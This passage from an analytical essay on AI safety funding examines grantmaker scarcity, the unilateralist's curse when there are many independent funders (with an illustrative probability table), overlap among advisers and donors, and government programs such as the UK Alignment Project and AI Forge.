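New funders also need experienced grantmakers, who are scarce. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor, according to Manifund, and had announced no winners from two calls for proposals, though it had planned to decide by summer. We don't know whether Belinsky's move caused the delay. The OpenAI Foundation was still short of staff, with three people publicly named on its AI resilience team. If it gives $250 million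 this year, that is about $83 million per named team member, compared with about $13 million for each of the roughly 75 staff Manifund attributes to Coefficient's AI work.

The more serious worry is that some projects make the world less safe, for example by publishing a dangerous method or turning politicians against AI regulation. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each relies on their own judgment, somebody will take the action more often than is optimal, because one overly optimistic person is enough.

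Suppose each funder wrongly backs a given harmful project with probability 5%. With ten funders who decide independently, the probability that at least one backs it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

More funders also make it less likely that everyone overlooks a good project. The table assumes that each funder wrongly rejects a good project 30% of the time and that any one of them can pay for it alone.

| Independent funders | At least one backs a harmful project | All reject a good project |
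|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | less than 0.001% |

If 90 good projects and 10 harmful ones apply, a single funder backs an average of 63 good ones and 0.5 harmful ones. A second funder adds about 19 good projects and half a harmful one, which is worthwhile unless a harmful project does about 40 times as much damage as a good one does good. Going from five funders to ten adds only 0.2 good projects and almost two harmful ones, which is not worthwhile if a harmful project does even an eighth as much damage as a good one does good.

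With these invented numbers, a few funders are much better than one, but ten may be worse than five. Lewars accepts that the curse is a serious objection and favors a handful of large funders, probably fewer than fifteen. If each funder has a 5% chance of backing a given harmful project, at least one of fifteen would back it 54% of the time, so the lower end of that range is safer. The danger is smaller for expensive projects that need several funders to agree.

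Funders can also reduce the danger by discussing their decisions with each other. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position have decided against it. But a donor who always deferred to the others would no longer correct their mistakes. The Future Fund shows both the appeal and the risk of adding a donor. Moskovitz welcomed it as a step toward a wider group of donors, while Berger later criticized the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from that period.

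### Are new funders really independent?

The table's second and third columns assume that funders err independently. If all ten follow one adviser, they act as a single funder and back the harmful project 5% of the time and miss the good one 30% of the time. If they follow the adviser on half of all projects and decide for themselves on the rest, the figures are about 23% and 15%. Shared judgment therefore protects against the curse but loses much of the benefit of having more funders.

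Coefficient advised more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025, and funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024. These donors can refuse a recommendation, but if they mostly take Coefficient's advice, they will share its blind spots. Outsiders can't easily check how often they follow that advice. Berger wrote in 2025 that Coefficient's public database generally left out grants from donors other than Good Ventures.

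Other funders share people. Ajeya Cotra, a former Coefficient grantmaker, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, both advise Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety program. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. A researcher rejected by one of these funders may meet the same person at another.

At SFF and Lightcone Commons, evaluators who don't work for Coefficient help decide where Moskovitz's money goes, so these grants can correct Coefficient's mistakes. But they would not protect the field if Moskovitz lost his fortune or changed his mind about funding it. Similarly, donors who depend on the same AI companies' shares could disagree about every grant and still all lose their money if those shares collapsed.

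BlueDot shows how a funder can specialize without becoming financially independent. In September 2026, it took over Coefficient's program for people changing careers, and it makes small grants quickly, which is the division of labor Lewars recommends. But Coefficient supports the program with a grant, which it could decline to renew.

An endowment would make the separation firmer. In the discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal, a commenter suggested giving a large sum permanently to a legally separate grantmaker. Moskovitz had once proposed this, but colleagues persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because a group he had funded for unrelated work later supported that official. He did not rule out an endowment if other funders failed to appear.

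### Public money

Governments have their own income and are less likely to go bankrupt than a donor. The UK's Alignment Project, run by the AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million (about $36 million) for alignment research, or about 2% of what Manifund expects private funders to give in 2026.

Only part of this fund's money is public. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and nobody has published how much each one gave. A group that refuses money from AI companies would have to decide whether it can accept a grant from the fund.

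In the United States, the university awards from DARPA and the National Science Foundation are part of AI Forge, which funds research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. If each institution won a $1.5 million award, the total would be about $194 million, a fifth of what Coefficient expects to give this year.

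These programs could lead private donors to give less, but any such effect would be hard to detect. Even if donors offset nine tenths of the Alignment Project's money, as in one case of the simple giving model, they would cut about $32 million from an annual total that is rising by almost $1.3 billion. The project has attracted private money, though its backers might otherwise have given the same sums to other safety research.

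Public programs also can't easily replace a donor such as Good Ventures, because they pay for different things. AI Forge's call is open to US universities, so Lightcone could not have used it to save its budget. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) says the program will avoid duplicating commercial work and focus on research "unique to national security needs". One of the program's stated aims is to support American dominance in AI, which suits research on making military AI harder to deceive but not research on how countries could jointly halt AI development.

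Governments can also stop funding suddenly. Development Innovation Ventures, a program at the US foreign aid agency USAID, was the largest recipient in a $150 million competition through which Open Philanthropy funded other grantmakers. Berger reported in March 2025 that turmoil at USAID had halted the program's work, and that Open Philanthropy was trying to keep its projects going. An AI safety group that replaced its main donor with public grants could likewise lose its funding after an election.
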